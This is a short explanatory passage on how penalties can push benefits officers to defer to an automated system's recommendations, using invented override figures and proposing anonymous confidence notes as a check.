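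A near-perfect record of overrides can be a sign that an officer is deferring to the machine. In the invented month, about 95% of the officer's overrides are correct at a threshold of 90%, compared with about 83% at a threshold of 50%. The fearful officer looks more accurate because she acts only on the most obvious errors, but she leaves more claimants with the wrong decision. An officer whose files contain only obvious errors would have an equally good record without being afraid. To tell the two apart, the office could let officers record how sure they were about a sample of the files they approved, in notes that their managers cannot trace to them. If officers often note that a recommendation they approved was probably wrong, the penalties are pushing them to defer.
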